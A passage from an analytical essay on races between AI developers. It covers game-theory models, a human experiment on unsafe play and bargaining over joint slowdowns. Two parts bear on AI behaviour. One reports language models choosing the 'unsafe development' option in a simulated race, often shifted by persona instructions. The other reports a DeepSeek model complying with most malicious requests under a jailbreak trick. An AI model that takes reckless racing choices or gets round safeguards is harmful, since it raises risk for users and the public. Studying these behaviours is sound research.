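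The contest's share of the avoidable risk also depends on how dangerous AI is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the contest's share averages 44 percent over the two orders, and harm to others accounts for the rest.

Gan inferred the strength of the contest rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing companies put half their chips into capability research and setting the value of a head start so that they choose that share. The calculation does show that impatience and harm to others can't explain such a fast race by themselves. Anything else that drives real companies, such as revenue from better models along the way, would be counted in this model as part of the contest.

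Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all choose the same speed as under the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of the progress it caused. Real companies publish late and keep some work private. Their findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

Restraint by a single company reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule binding all three. If one company cuts its research to the rule's 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. With a smaller prize, the rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

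In Gan's model, companies can't respond to a rival's choices, so a company that slows down can't make its restraint conditional on its rival's. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, which is why one leader's slowdown can end the race there. Real companies can also change course, but the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model has only one rival to convince. A real leader would also need the third-place company to hold back.

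## What developers do when they are behind

A leader considering a slowdown has to guess how its rivals will react. A developer that is behind may give up, which would leave the leader free to take its time. Or it may take more risks, because it has less to lose.

### Giving up or gambling

In the 1980s, economists studying patent races worked out why a firm that is behind might give up. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, and the firm in second place must spend another $20 million to finish its research. The leader is so far ahead that the follower wins only if the leader's approach fails, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. The follower would be paying $20 million for an expected $10 million, so it quits. If the leader can watch the follower and match any burst of effort, even a small lead can make the follower quit, since it would spend more and still be second. A follower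 has more reason to continue if it can work in secret, or if one discovery could put it ahead.

The leader then can't slow down as much as it likes, because the follower should rejoin the race if the leader's slowing down raises the follower's chance of winning above 20 percent.

AI development doesn't resemble a patent race very closely. The runner-up in a patent race earns nothing, but the company with the second-best AI model still has paying customers. Following is also cheaper than leading when the follower can copy. Chinese developers have been months behind American ones since at least 2023 and are still competing.

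An AI developer that is behind might gamble by skipping a month of testing. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute may take a similar risk by sending its goalkeeper forward for a corner, because conceding a second goal would hardly matter. Skipping tests saves money, so a follower that can't outspend the leader can still afford it. But an AI catastrophe would hurt the follower too, so the comparison holds only for a developer that considers losing nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

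Fear of falling behind can also make companies reckless while they are still level with their rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that finish 1.5 times as fast if they ignore safety, but risk a setback in which they lose everything. When the prize is large and can be won soon, two reckless companies do better than two careful ones if the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, because 1.5 × (1 − 0.33) is about 1. Above 33 percent, both would do better if both were careful.

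Suppose a company thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless. If the company is reckless, it wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a reckless one, for an average of three quarters. If it is careful, it gets half against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one, for an average of one quarter. Recklessness is the better bet until the chance of a setback reaches 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, companies end up in a reckless race that none of them wants, because a careful company gets nothing if its rival is reckless.

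A leader's pause could also prompt the follower to sprint. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which this is one of four possible outcomes. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect.

### An AI race played for money

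Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them anonymously and told them each represented a company racing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points, worth two pence each:

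| Points for the participant | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

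The rules imply these average earnings for two players who behave alike:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points |

The temptation to cheat is strong even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, raising expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

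Participants chose the unsafe option in 64 percent of decisions after the first round when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

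The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When a participant had just chosen safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

The effect of being behind was smaller. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to about 57 percent. A one-step gap is substantial, since the rival has to make two more unsafe moves than the participant to open it. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis ignores what participants did in the first round (p = 0.11).

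The paper's evidence is therefore weaker than its title suggests. Among participants who had chosen unsafe in the previous round, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again. Across all histories, players who were behind did not choose unsafe significantly more often than players who were ahead. Falling behind could still have a real effect, which would be masked because reckless players tend to get ahead by being reckless.

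The response to the rival's move is better supported, but still uncertain. Some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, which can look like copying. In an analysis that allows for this, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe move in return by only 1.3, and the result just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

If people do copy each other, they copy caution too, so a leader that slowed down could expect some restraint from its follower straight away. That prospect is more hopeful than Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the follower races until it has caught up.

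### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. These are the results for six of the seven models in their main comparison:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | What best predicted later choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
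| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing clearly |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but it hardly reacted to its rival. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, while people changed their behaviour far less. A theoretical model of the game predicts a switch similar to Claude's, from 99 percent unsafe play at the lowest risk to 2 percent at the highest.

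People also differed more from one another. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns.

Only some models took more risks when they were behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent of the time in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 percent of the time whatever its position. When GPT-5-nano was told that someone who liked risk ran its company, it chose the unsafe option more often in the lead (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent), probably again because reckless players get ahead.

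Such instructions had a larger effect than anything that happened in the race. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. The only model Pham and colleagues tested thoroughly for this was the small Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but until someone tests them the same way, their choices in response to a description of a race may not show how they would plan one.

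### From a game to a company

The experiment tests only how much risk people take once they are committed to a race. It can't show whether a trailing developer would give up, because participants could not quit and would have saved nothing by doing so.

The danger in the game also differs from the one that worries AI researchers. A setback hurts only the player who caused it, and only if that player wins or ties, so a player who is going to lose can choose unsafe without risk and earn more points by doing so. An AI catastrophe would hurt the loser too. Real followers therefore have a reason for caution that the participants lacked, and the experiment may exaggerate how reckless followers are.

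Participants also played for a few pounds against a stranger they could not talk to, and they saw the stranger's move after every round. Companies have several rivals, can make threats and offers, and learn about each other's safety work late or not at all. Their leads come from skill and money as well as from skipped precautions.

The game shows that a race can make people reckless even if they are not hostile or unusually bold. If ordinary participants respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves for two pounds, fear of a rival could plausibly cause similar behaviour when billions are at stake. No laboratory game can measure how strong the effect would be in a company.

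### The case for staying near the front

Some people who fear a catastrophe conclude that careful developers should be among the leaders. Anthropic is the main example. Its seven founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 because, they say, they wanted one that put safety first. Vox reported in 2023 that they thought safety research needed experiments on the most advanced models, which hardly anyone but a few rich companies could build. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, called the research "very, very bottlenecked" by the lack of such experiments. Building the models is expensive, so the company also had to succeed commercially.

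The founders also hoped to change how other companies behave, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Competitors can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. By his own account, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations, though they may not adopt it.

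Influence over governments is another reason. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a forum post, describes the aim as "a seat at the table" when politicians decide on AI policy. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) mostly criticizes Anthropic but accepts that commercial success helps a company influence policy, and thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

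None of these reasons requires being in first place. A company close behind the leader can still run experiments on advanced models, compete for staff and talk to legislators. Amodei says that the Race to the Top also works from further back, though less powerfully. Yet Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic had said "you can't do safety from second place". That is true only of spending a lead, because only the developer in front has one.

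Leaving the race would also have a downside if the others continued. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument against asking careful companies to stop on their own and raise the alarm. He supports working for a global pause but expects it probably won't happen. Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) summarizes his view that, in that case, survival may depend on having people inside the leading companies who take the danger seriously. Zvi disagrees. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

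### Whether one more competitor makes the race worse

The main objection is that another strong competitor shortens everyone's lead, as the race model in *Racing to the precipice* predicts for extra teams in general. It may matter, though, whether the newcomer is careful. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, each finds the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and complete precautions would take 15 months. By the formula *D*/*e*, A can afford a safety level of 0.4. Then a careful developer, C, joins them. The paper gives every team the same enmity, but its reasoning extends to teams that differ, in which case the rival with the lowest *D*/*e* sets the leader's limit:

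| Who is in the race | Most safety the leader can afford |
|---|---|
| A, with B six months behind | 0.4 |
| C joins three months behind A and minds losing as much as B does | 0.2 |
| C joins three months behind A and hardly minds losing (enmity 0.2) | 0.4 |
| C joins three months ahead of A | 0.2 |

C does no harm in second place if it doesn't mind losing. But when C leads, A is close behind and willing to skip precautions, so C can take only half the precautions that A could take in the lead without being overtaken, however careful C wants to be.

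The model assumes that A fears disaster as much as anyone and would have spent its whole lead on safety. If A instead thought there was no danger, it would take no precautions, and C's 0.2 would be an improvement. The case for putting a careful developer in front therefore depends on its rivals underestimating the danger. If they compete hard but recognize the danger, it is better for C to stay behind them or out of the race.

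A company that has raised billions from investors may find it hard to stay indifferent to losing. Anthropic seems to have foreseen this problem. Vox reported in 2023 that the company planned to let a trust with no financial stake in it eventually choose three of its five directors.

On one reading of Anthropic's conduct, the company intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which may be too short for the strategy to work.

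The usual reply is that the race would go on without Anthropic, which is very likely true, since investors would still want to fund AI and the company's researchers could work elsewhere. Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) reports that Amodei says flatly that others will go ahead regardless. But without Anthropic, the race could be slower, or the developer in front could have a longer lead. Every company in a prisoner's dilemma can also correctly say that the others would race without it.

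*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, another forum post, offers a more careful defence. If language models turn out not to lead to human-level AI, Anthropic's research on them will be less useful, but its part in speeding them up will also have done less harm. This limits how badly the strategy can go wrong in that case, but it doesn't show whether the benefit would outweigh the harm if language models do lead to human-level AI.

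### Evidence that would decide between them

The dispute is partly about facts that outsiders could check. If competition from Anthropic makes its rivals careless, we would expect them to spend less time testing their models when Anthropic is about to release a strong one. If Anthropic's example makes them more careful, we would expect them to adopt its practices soon after it does, including demanding ones such as holding back a finished model. Adopting easy practices, such as publishing longer safety reports, would be much weaker evidence.

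The need to build advanced models can also be tested. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers worked on faults in small open models, and anyone can pay to use a released model such as Claude Opus 4.8 as a researcher, so outsiders could do much of that work without building a model. But the trial on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 required access that only Anthropic could give. If outside researchers with that kind of access made equally good progress, Anthropic would have less reason to build such models itself.

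The best test of leading by example is what rivals do when a careful leader slows down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training a model. If competitors delay their training too, that would support the argument for leading by example. If they speed up, Anthropic will have given up part of its lead and made its rivals less careful. The result will be hard to interpret because competitors also respond to accidents and government pressure. Their internal schedules would help separate these causes, but companies rarely publish them.

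## How a lead changes the terms of a deal

A leading developer can offer its rivals a deal in which everyone slows down, rather than slowing down first and hoping they follow. It can also ask for something in return for giving up its advantage. Bargaining theory has a formula for how much it can expect to get.

### Splitting the gain from a deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how. He required first that no other agreement be better for both of them. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. The result shouldn't change if they rule out options they wouldn't have chosen anyway, or if one of them measures satisfaction in different units. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains, measuring each gain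 from that side's disagreement payoff.

The rule becomes simple when one side can hand value to the other without losing any on the way. The total gain is then fixed, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So each side gets

disagreement payoff + half of the total gain from agreeing

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers each value survival at 100 and full control of the technology at another 100. If they race, they survive with probability 0.6, and the leader gets 80 percent of the control. If they make a deal, they survive with probability 0.9 and can divide control however they like.

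The leader's disagreement payoff is 0.6 × 180 = 108 and the follower's is 0.6 × 120 = 72, so a race is worth 180 to them together. A deal is worth 0.9 × 300 = 270. If they split the gain of 90 equally, the leader gets 108 + 45 = 153 and the follower gets 72 + 45 = 117, which they can arrange by giving the leader 70 percent of the control. The leader gives up ten percentage points of control, and its chance of survival rises from 60 to 90 percent.

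Equivalently, each side gets half of the 270, plus or minus half the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. That difference is 36, so the leader gets 135 + 18 = 153 and the follower gets 135 − 18 = 117. A move that raises both disagreement payoffs equally doesn't change the terms.

Nash assumed that the bargainers are equally skilled and know each other's preferences, an assumption that doesn't hold for real companies and governments. In experiments, some people reach agreements like those the theory predicts, while others settle for any simple arrangement that suits both sides. The formula is therefore more useful for working out which side a change favors than for predicting the terms themselves.

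### Spending the lead before the talks

Suppose the leader first spends most of its lead on safety work and only then offers a deal. Its own precautions make a race less dangerous, but it would now win less of the control:

| What the leader does first | Chance of surviving a race | Leader's share of control in a race | No deal: leader / follower | Deal: leader / follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lead | 60% | 80% | 108 / 72 | 153 / 117 |
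| Spends most of its lead | 70% | 60% | 112 / 98 | 142 / 128 |
| Spends it with better results | 80% | 60% | 128 / 112 | 143 / 127 |

In the second row, spending the lead raises the leader's disagreement payoff by 4 but lowers what it gets from a deal by 11. The follower's disagreement payoff rises by 26, because the follower benefits from both a safer race and a larger share of control.

Whether the leader should spend its lead therefore depends on how likely a deal is. If *p* is the chance of a deal, the leader expects 108 + 45*p* if it keeps its lead and 112 + 30*p* if it spends it, so keeping the lead is better when *p* is above about 27 percent. If the safety work is more productive, as in the last row, spending the lead gives 128 + 15*p*, and the leader should keep its lead only if the chance of a deal is above about 67 percent.

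The leader's interest here differs from everyone else's. With a 50 percent chance of a deal, keeping the lead is worth 130.5 to the leader and spending it is worth 127 (using the second row), so the leader keeps it. But the chance of survival is then 75 percent, rather than the 80 percent it would be if the leader spent the lead. People outside both companies, who don't care which company has control, would want the lead spent unless that made a deal much less likely.

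Spending the lead might make a deal less likely, because there is less to gain from one once the race is safer (60 in total instead of 90). It might also make a deal more likely. Lifland wants the United States to pause partly because a pause would show China that the United States is serious. In the example, if the leader starts with a 50 percent chance of a deal, spending its lead is worthwhile for the leader only if doing so raises that chance to about 62 percent.

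A leader can also weaken its bargaining position by fearing a race more. Suppose it thinks the chance of surviving a race is 50 percent while the follower still thinks it is 60, and both know this. The leader now expects only 90 from a race, and its payoff from a deal falls from 153 to 144. A chief executive who writes essays on how dangerous the race has become shows rivals how much the company wants a deal. If the rivals come to agree with the essays, the leader loses less, because its payoff is 150 when both sides put the chance of survival at 50 percent.

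### What the follower can use against the leader

The follower gains from that last change. If the chance of surviving a race falls to 0.5, the leader's disagreement payoff falls by 18 to 90, while the follower's falls by only 12 to 60. The follower's deal payoff therefore rises from 117 to 120. This means a follower could improve its terms by threatening to skip its safety tests if the talks fail.

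Carrying out this threat would leave the follower 12 worse off, so it would have no reason to do so once the talks had failed, and the leader can work this out. Nash, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to bargainers who make threats, and assumed that they are bound to carry them out. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, objects that nobody has to bind themselves in this way. In the example, the follower would want to bind itself only if it thought a deal was more than 80 percent likely, because the threat gains it 3 if there is a deal and loses it 12 if there isn't.

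The threat is much stronger if skipping tests would also gain the follower ground. Suppose it would raise the follower's share of control from 20 to 45 percent. The follower then gets 72.5 from the more dangerous race, slightly more than from the original one, so the leader should expect it to race that way without any promise. The table compares this with other ways the follower's position could change:

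| If the talks fail | No deal: leader / follower | Deal: leader / follower |
|---|---|---|
| The race goes on as before | 108 / 72 | 153 / 117 |
| The follower makes the race more dangerous and gains no ground | 90 / 60 | 150 / 120 |
| The follower makes it more dangerous and gets 45% of control | 77.5 / 72.5 | 137.5 / 132.5 |
| The follower has already drawn level, with no added danger | 90 / 90 | 135 / 135 |

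Catching up helps the follower most, and it requires no threat. If the leader has paused development for the talks, the follower can catch up by prolonging them. A company with a three-month lead might lose it after two and a half to four months of talks. The leader can protect itself by continuing to build until both sides sign, or by setting a date after which it will resume.

Countries can also negotiate over how a follower catches up. Anthropic describes Chinese companies training their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which they can do because US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to end this practice, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Until the bill becomes law, the United States can offer to leave this route open, and China can offer inspections in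 return.

A follower can also publish its model's weights. This could take customers from the leader and help other developers catch up. It could also add to the danger, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and some models have weak ones to begin with. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a DeepSeek model went along with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. A follower that earns little from its model loses little by giving it away, so its threat to do so is easy to believe. But it can use that threat only once per model, since it can't take the weights back. Many companies also publish weights for ordinary commercial reasons, which makes it hard to tell a threat from a business plan.

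Governments have the harsher option of threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a world in which states use such threats, for example of cyberattacks, to deter each other from trying to dominate through AI. In the constructed example, suppose sabotage would cut the leader's share of control from 80 to 60 percent without making the race more dangerous. If the talks failed, sabotage would give the follower a payoff of 84, which beats doing nothing, so the threat is credible and raises the follower's payoff from a deal to 129. But if retaliation would lower the chance of survival to 50 percent, sabotage would give the follower only 70. That is less than it would get by doing nothing, so the threat would not be credible.

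Finally, the follower can refuse to join. With only two sides this gives it no special advantage, because a refusal leaves each of them 45 worse off. With several companies, one might hope to stay out while the others slow down, gaining both a safer world and a better place in the race. A deal can remove this temptation by taking effect only when every competitor has signed, an idea that Bova and colleagues take from the economics of public goods. But every company, including the one in last place, then has a veto.

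### When the deal itself makes the follower stronger

The example so far assumes that both sides keep to the deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon, a political scientist, asked why countries fight when fighting is costly and they could agree in advance on roughly the outcome a war would produce. One of his answers is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides want the deal but one will later gain by breaking it.

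A country that is weak now but will soon be strong would like to promise its neighbour that it will not use its future strength to demand more. But nobody can hold it to that promise, and once it is strong, it will have good reason to break it. The neighbour may then prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's account, the neighbour fears the peace it will have to accept later. It need not expect an attack, and it is not mistaken about anybody's motives. Before the First World War, for example, Russia could have promised Austria-Hungary that it would show restraint in the Balkans as the Russian army grew, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

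In a joint slowdown where the leader gives up its lead, the follower is the side that grows stronger. Suppose the follower draws level during the slowdown and then asks for new terms. It can get 90 by racing from a level position, so it won't accept less than that. The leader has to compare what it can expect at that point with the 108 it would get by racing now:

| Chance of surviving under the deal | Leader's payoff if the original terms hold | If they bargain again once level | The most a level follower would leave it |
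|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 153 | 135 | 180 |
| 70% | 123 | 105 | 120 |
| 65% | 115.5 | 97.5 | 105 |

With a 90 percent chance of survival, the leader should accept the deal even though it expects the follower to break it. At 70 percent, it should accept only if it expects the follower to be more generous than Nash's formula predicts. At 65 percent, it should race, because even the most generous offer that the follower would honor after catching up is worth less to the leader than racing now. Both sides would be better off with a binding deal.

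The last row illustrates a general rule. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the sides gain by agreeing. In the example, the follower's disagreement payoff rises by 18, from 72 to 90, while a deal with a 65 percent chance of survival gains the two sides only 15. By the same rule, if a war between two patient countries would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, they can't avoid it when one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

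The more a deal improves everyone's chance of survival, the more betrayal it can withstand, so leaders that take the danger seriously have less to fear from this problem. A leader that thinks the race is fairly safe, or doubts that a slowdown would help much, has good reason to worry about the terms it will face once its lead is gone.

### Giving ground in steps

Powell's rule suggests making the shift slower. If a leader gives up its lead over two years instead of two months, less power shifts at each step, and each side can stop if the other does. The leader also has to receive something of value at each step, such as access for its inspectors to another of the follower's data centres. Otherwise it will end up level with the follower and have gained nothing, just as if it had given up its lead all at once.

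Some concessions can't be made in small steps. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland, which refused partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell compares such concessions to giving up a mountain pass, which may be tiny but suddenly makes whoever holds it much more likely to win a war. The sides can usually settle if a concession changes the balance only slightly. For an AI developer, a month's delay is a small concession, but handing over the weights of its best model would greatly strengthen the other side at once.

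The leader does better if both sides slow down together, each on the condition that the other does too, because its lead in months then doesn't shrink. By the formula for catch-up time given earlier, if both halve the speed of their own research, the capability gap eventually halves, but the lead in months and the catch-up time stay the same. The follower may find this harder to accept because it gives up its hope of catching up, so it will want something else, such as a guaranteed share of the profits or more chips for serving customers. Each side also has to be able to see what the other is doing, which is a separate problem.

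Companies have an advantage over countries here because a government can enforce their agreements. Nash's later paper assumes that agreements are enforceable, and Fearon's problem arises because states have no authority above them to enforce theirs. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Amodei wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. The companies need the government's help because competition law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The rule exists for a good reason, since three companies that agree to slow down might also be agreeing to keep prices high. Yildirim notes that the companies' worries about antitrust law have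 made many people suspicious of their motives.

### Sharing the winnings

Developers can make winning less valuable instead of promising to go slowly. Under a *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. The money goes to causes that benefit people generally, so companies don't have to give it to their rivals.

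Bova and colleagues add this clause to the race model in which the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, *D*/*e*. A promise by every company to donate most of the prize works like a cut in enmity, and the size of the cut depends on each company's opinion of the causes. This opinion is scored from 0 to 1, where 0 means the company likes the donations as much as keeping the money and 1 means it finds them as bad as a disaster.

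In the earlier case, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4. If the companies rate the donations at 0.3, then by the paper's formulas a promise to give away 68 percent of the prize lets the leader take full precautions. The leader's expected payoff doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, and the follower's rises from 0.20 to 0.64. The leader gains despite giving away most of the prize because its risk of causing a disaster falls from 60 percent to zero.

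Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign a deal when the race is more dangerous, for instance because there are more competitors. They also suggest signing before anyone knows who will lead, and argue that companies would rarely want to back out later.

That last claim is too optimistic about leaders. A leader far enough ahead to take full precautions without the clause gains nothing from it and loses part of the prize. In the paper's main example, which has two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, there is a 56 percent chance that the company that turns out to be ahead has such a large lead and would prefer no clause. It might also be able to escape the clause. Bova and colleagues mention the concern that a company with such enormous profits could disrupt legal proceedings against it.

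OpenAI once made such a promise by capping what its investors could earn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap was meant to keep the company from chasing unlimited profit and releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The cap was generous, since Microsoft could earn up to 100 times its initial investment. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 did so on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI moved to a structure without caps. It restructured in October 2025, and its non-profit foundation now owns about a quarter of the shares. The foundation can still use its share of the profits for the public good, but there is no longer a limit on what investors can earn. A company that can remove a cap when it needs money will probably do so before the profits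 arrive.

### Promising to stop and help

OpenAI also promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI before it did. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

In the constructed example, stopping to help the leader can leave the follower better off than racing, even if it gets no control at all. If they then survive with probability 0.9, the follower's payoff is 90, which is more than the 72 it gets by racing but less than the 117 it could have bargained for. Stopping beats racing whenever the follower believes that the leader, freed from competition, has more than a 72 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. This is why it makes sense for the charter to include the condition that the other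 project be safety-conscious.

Like a merger with the runner-up, the promise would also help the leader. With it, a leader three months ahead of the second company and nine months ahead of the third could use nine months of lead instead of three.

The weakness of OpenAI's promise to assist a rival is in deciding when it applies. OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival's values were compatible and whether the rival was close to success. The wording suits a race with one clear leader. When several companies are a few months apart, they could all have a good chance of success within two years, and each could say that the others should be assisting it.

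The promise also lasted only as long as OpenAI wanted it to. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman had written that month that AGI is like a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things, and that the solution is to share it widely so that nobody holds the ring. Wide sharing might reduce the prize for winning, as a windfall clause would, but unlike the promise, it gives the leader no extra time.

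### Negotiating from strength

Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China argues for building up a lead before negotiating, because productive talks on AI safety are most likely when the United States has a large advantage in capability. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

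Nash's formula supports part of this. If the leader in the constructed example could expect 95 percent of the control from a race instead of 80, its payoff from a deal would rise from 153 to 162, but the follower would still gain 45 by agreeing. A larger lead gets the leader better terms without giving the follower any more reason to sign. If the lead also makes the race safer, because the leader can take more precautions, both sides have less to gain from a deal. Likewise, the companies have the most reason to sign the windfall clause when the race is close and dangerous. Anthropic is probably right that a close race makes companies behave worse without an agreement, which is also why they would gain more from having one.

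A better argument for strength is that a clear lead keeps the follower from overestimating what it would get from a race. Suppose the leader expects 80 percent of the control from a race, while the follower wrongly expects 60 percent. Together they value a race at 204 instead of 180, so they see a gain of only 66 from a deal, and a less promising deal might fail. If the lead were indisputable, the follower would correct its estimate. Even a small lead would be enough if the follower could see it, which gives a leader a reason to show a rival what its unreleased models can do.

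But feeling strong can also make the leader unwilling to deal. In 1903 Japan repeatedly offered Russia a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. According to Fearon, the Tsar's government refused to make real concessions because it was sure of its military superiority and thought Japan would have to settle for less. Japan's chief of staff gave his country about a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't convince the Russians of this, because they had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation would have given away Japan's plans. Japan went to war in 1904.

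A growing lead also makes the leader's promises hard to believe. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the United States leads by one to two years, and its lead attracts allies and talent that widen it further. Beijing would then face a rival that could rewrite any agreement a year later. A government that expects this has a reason to act, through sabotage or worse, before the gap becomes decisive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory in this way and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

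Fearon's remedy is for the rising side to limit its own new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals take some too. A leader that wanted to negotiate from strength could similarly offer to stop its lead from growing. Anthropic's paper instead calls for democracies to hold a lasting lead so that they can get favourable terms from authoritarian states, but that lead would itself make China doubt those terms.

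If the United States waits to negotiate until it has the lead Anthropic wants, there may also be little development left to slow down. Anthropic wants that lead secured by 2028, and it expects transformative AI to have arrived by then.

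## What keeps a mutual slowdown from being broken

Two rivals that have agreed to slow down each have a reason to cheat. If one secretly resumes capability work (a *breakout*) while the other keeps its promise, it can gain ground without a race. The other side can respond by restarting its own development, but only within its *response window*, the time it has to discover a breakout and still respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a pause between two countries and works out how much monitoring they need for a window of a given length, and what happens as the window shrinks.

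### What a joint pause adds

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause is hardly safer when both countries take part than when the leader pauses alone. The chance of catastrophe is 27 percent if both pause, 29 percent if only the leader does, and 80 percent if both race. But a joint pause can last longer, because the gap between the two countries stays fixed, while a leader that pauses alone has to resume after 12 months or be overtaken.

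| Length of joint pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |
| 48 months | 1.5% |

These figures depend on both countries keeping the deal and continuing their safety research, and on the danger ending once one of them completes development. If each country's systems stay dangerous until that country finishes, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe. This is partly because Gan assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

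### How much monitoring deters a breakout

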